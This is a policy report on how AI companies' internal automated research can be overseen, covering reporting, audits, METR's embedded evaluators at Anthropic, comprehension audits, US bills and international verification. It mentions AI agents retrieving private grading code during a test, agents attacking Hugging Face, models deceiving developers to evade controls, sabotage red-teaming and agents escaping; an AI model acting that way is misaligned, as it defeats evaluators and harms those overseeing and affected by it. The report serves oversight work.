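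In August, for example, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic added in the private version of the same report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". But its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

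In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

Companies could also publish figures on how well their oversight works. *Comprehension Audits* describes an earlier proposal for "oversight red-teaming", in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage experiments and records how often its normal checks catch the sabotage. That rate would be more useful than the share of code written by AI, though a company could still make the test too easy.

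Incident reports are meant to reveal particular failures. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that retrieved private grading code in July injured nobody and were in a hacking test, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a similar case would count.

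A company can report only what it notices, and its first account may be badly wrong. The early belief that only one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face lasted until outsiders investigated.

### Outside audits

In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company follows a standard or its own rules. How much an audit reveals depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to *Comprehension Audits*, auditors for this standard check that management processes exist, but not whether staff understand the systems they build. A voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum gives evaluators access to models, data and documents, but doesn't require access to the underlying code or the people who wrote it.

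A more demanding scheme by Brundage and colleagues has four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors have deep access for months and can interview staff about how the company works in practice. They could discover, for instance, that a review required by the company's framework had become a formality.

Testing only the finished model would miss this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do serious damage inside the company before anyone considered releasing it. Much of the risk also depends on whether the company's monitors cover all of its agents and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest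 in the conclusion, but the events of July support its argument.

Four developers let outsiders examine their internal use of AI in the month-long pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A study like this can compare companies, but in 2026 its assessment could be out of date within a month.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an independent tester who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting a permanent team of them. The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

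METR worked at Anthropic on a temporary assignment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic showed METR internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, as well as test scores for unreleased models. Lorica notes that it did not give METR unrestricted access to those models or to its internal systems.

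The permanent arrangement began in October. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators.

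Embedded evaluators could check some promises fairly easily. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, an evaluator with access to the usage records could see whether a researcher used the new model to improve its successor. They would find it harder to check whether staff who moved to safety teams now do safety work, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Six evaluators would also have little chance of finding a project that a company hid from them.

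METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, concluded that the company would be unable to silence the evaluators. Anthropic cannot block their conclusions, but it can keep some of their evidence from being published. It can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

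METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence from its autumn assessment, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know they are taking METR's word for much of it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

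The bank comparison is weakest on who can remove the evaluators, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

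Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money or operations. The criteria don't address friendships between evaluators and staff. Still, METR published a less reassuring conclusion about Anthropic's threshold than the company's own, which suggests that METR can be a useful check. Gyges is right that it has no power to stop anything. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

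Access is also of limited use without good methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that results are hard to compare when evaluators use different methods, and that repeating a test may require a model's weights. An evaluator who tests a model without its harness may misjudge what the company's agents can do.

### Testing whether people understand the research

An evaluator could read every log at a company and still not know whether anyone there understands the research. *Comprehension Audits*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, proposes to find out by questioning the people responsible. Suppose agents run 300 experiments and recommend a new mix of training data, which two researchers approve for the next model. Those two would have to answer for all of it, however little of the work they did. The process would run as follows:

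1. Outside auditors spend time at the company learning its systems and methods, then follow its research as it happens.
2. They select the new data mix for an audit, either at random or because the records suggest that nobody reviewed it properly.
3. They study the code, results and decision records without telling the researchers.
4. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the researchers can't learn what they should already have known.
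5. In a session of perhaps 90 minutes, they ask why the team chose this mix, what it depends on, how it could fail and what it did about any odd results. The researchers may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions.
6. The auditors grade the answers, and the researchers can ask for corrections or appeal to a review board.
7. The auditors later look for patterns across many audits and recommend changes to how the company works.

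To pass, the team must properly answer every question about the design, the software and the research process, though only one member needs to know each answer. It needs only good familiarity with the results. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. The team fails if it has a single critical gap or a pattern of weak answers about an important part of the work. If the gap is less serious, the team gets a conditional pass and a deadline for closing it. Researchers get no credit for what they learned after they approved the work.

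After a failure, the company would have to stop developing the data mix and couldn't use any model that depended on it, even internally, until the researchers had shown that they understood the mix. Most safeguards tied to release would not restrict internal use, so this proposal is unusually relevant to RSI. After repeated failures, a team would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. The restrictions would stay in place during an appeal, and a team that missed its meeting would have to stop work until the meeting took place. To encourage honest answers, a failure would not count against anyone in a performance review.

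A small number of random audits could detect a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, the chance that 17 audits find at least one failure is 1 − 0.75<sup>17</sup>, or about 99%. If only 5% would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. Auditors looking for rare failures would therefore have to rely on warning signs, such as large changes that people approved within minutes.

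These audits test understanding, so they could miss sabotage. A researcher might explain a training program well but have overlooked a single harmful line in it. The auditors would also need to be as expert as the people they question, and many such experts already work for AI companies. The proposal is meant to prevent research from advancing far beyond what the people responsible for it understand, but this limit also gives a company in a race a reason not to adopt it alone.

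### What Congress might require

A law could apply the same checks to every company and prevent them from dismissing their evaluators. Amodei set out five principles for such a law in November, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
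- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. The government could block internal training and use as well as public release.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit, such as a waiting period, would prevent full RSI.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

In June, Amodei wanted outsiders to test models for their ability to automate AI research, but his proposal would only have let the government block a model's deployment. A company barred from releasing a dangerous model might still have used it to build the next one. His November proposal would let the government prevent that, subject to a defined procedure meant to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

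Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched these principles. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from the company. It would have overridden so much state law that he didn't think it was clearly better than passing no bill. A month later, Amodei publicly supported letting states pass stricter laws.

Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how directly they would reach automated research inside a company:

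| Proposal | Does it reach internal research? |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Not through fixed rules, because it sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Not through its main requirement, which is approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, by placing government evaluators inside companies and allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles, but it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in early 2027, those measures would begin in the second half of 2028. Clark puts the chance of full RSI by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

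None of the proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might be willing to cooperate on safety.

The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should make sure this monitoring works, and an outside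 auditor or evaluator should check it independently. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord applies during training, so on paper it covers more of a company's internal work than most existing law does. But it is two pages long and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

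### Checking a slowdown between companies and countries

Companies that agree to slow down together need to know the others are keeping their word. Evaluators at each company could confirm this without passing on its secrets. For example, they could report that all four leading developers had observed a waiting period, but not what their new models could do. In Conitzer's analysis, this information might be enough to keep companies from starting RSI when they all believe they share the same large risk.

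Countries are harder to check. Anthropic has suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American. Inspectors can count missiles and watch a country destroy them. But AI chips have many legitimate uses, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a more powerful model.

A very large training run is difficult to hide completely. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months and draw tens of megawatts of power. But if algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold in a year, about 5,400 chips could then produce the same capability over three months. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs would have to lower its limit repeatedly, and the runs it covered would become easier to hide.

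Sales records, electricity use and satellite images could help inspectors estimate how many chips a country has and where they are. Monitoring equipment in a data centre might also show that thousands of chips were working closely together for weeks, as they do in pretraining. Automated research would be harder to identify, because research agents use chips mainly to run an existing model, as a company does when it answers customers' questions. A country could therefore stop all its large training runs and still have a huge number of agents looking for better algorithms.

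To tell the difference, inspectors would probably need to see what the chips were computing, which could expose military secrets or the methods behind a country's best models. American companies are unlikely to show Chinese inspectors the information that Anthropic kept out of METR's report. Inspectors would also have to look abroad, because a company can rent chips in another country. Stanton quotes Amodei's proposal to block China's remote access to data centres. This would restrict such rentals but would not help the two governments check on each other.

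The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than a slowdown. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to China's account, AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

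US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this. None of these announcements limited automated research or provided for inspections. Still, if an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning through the incident channel might keep China from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack.
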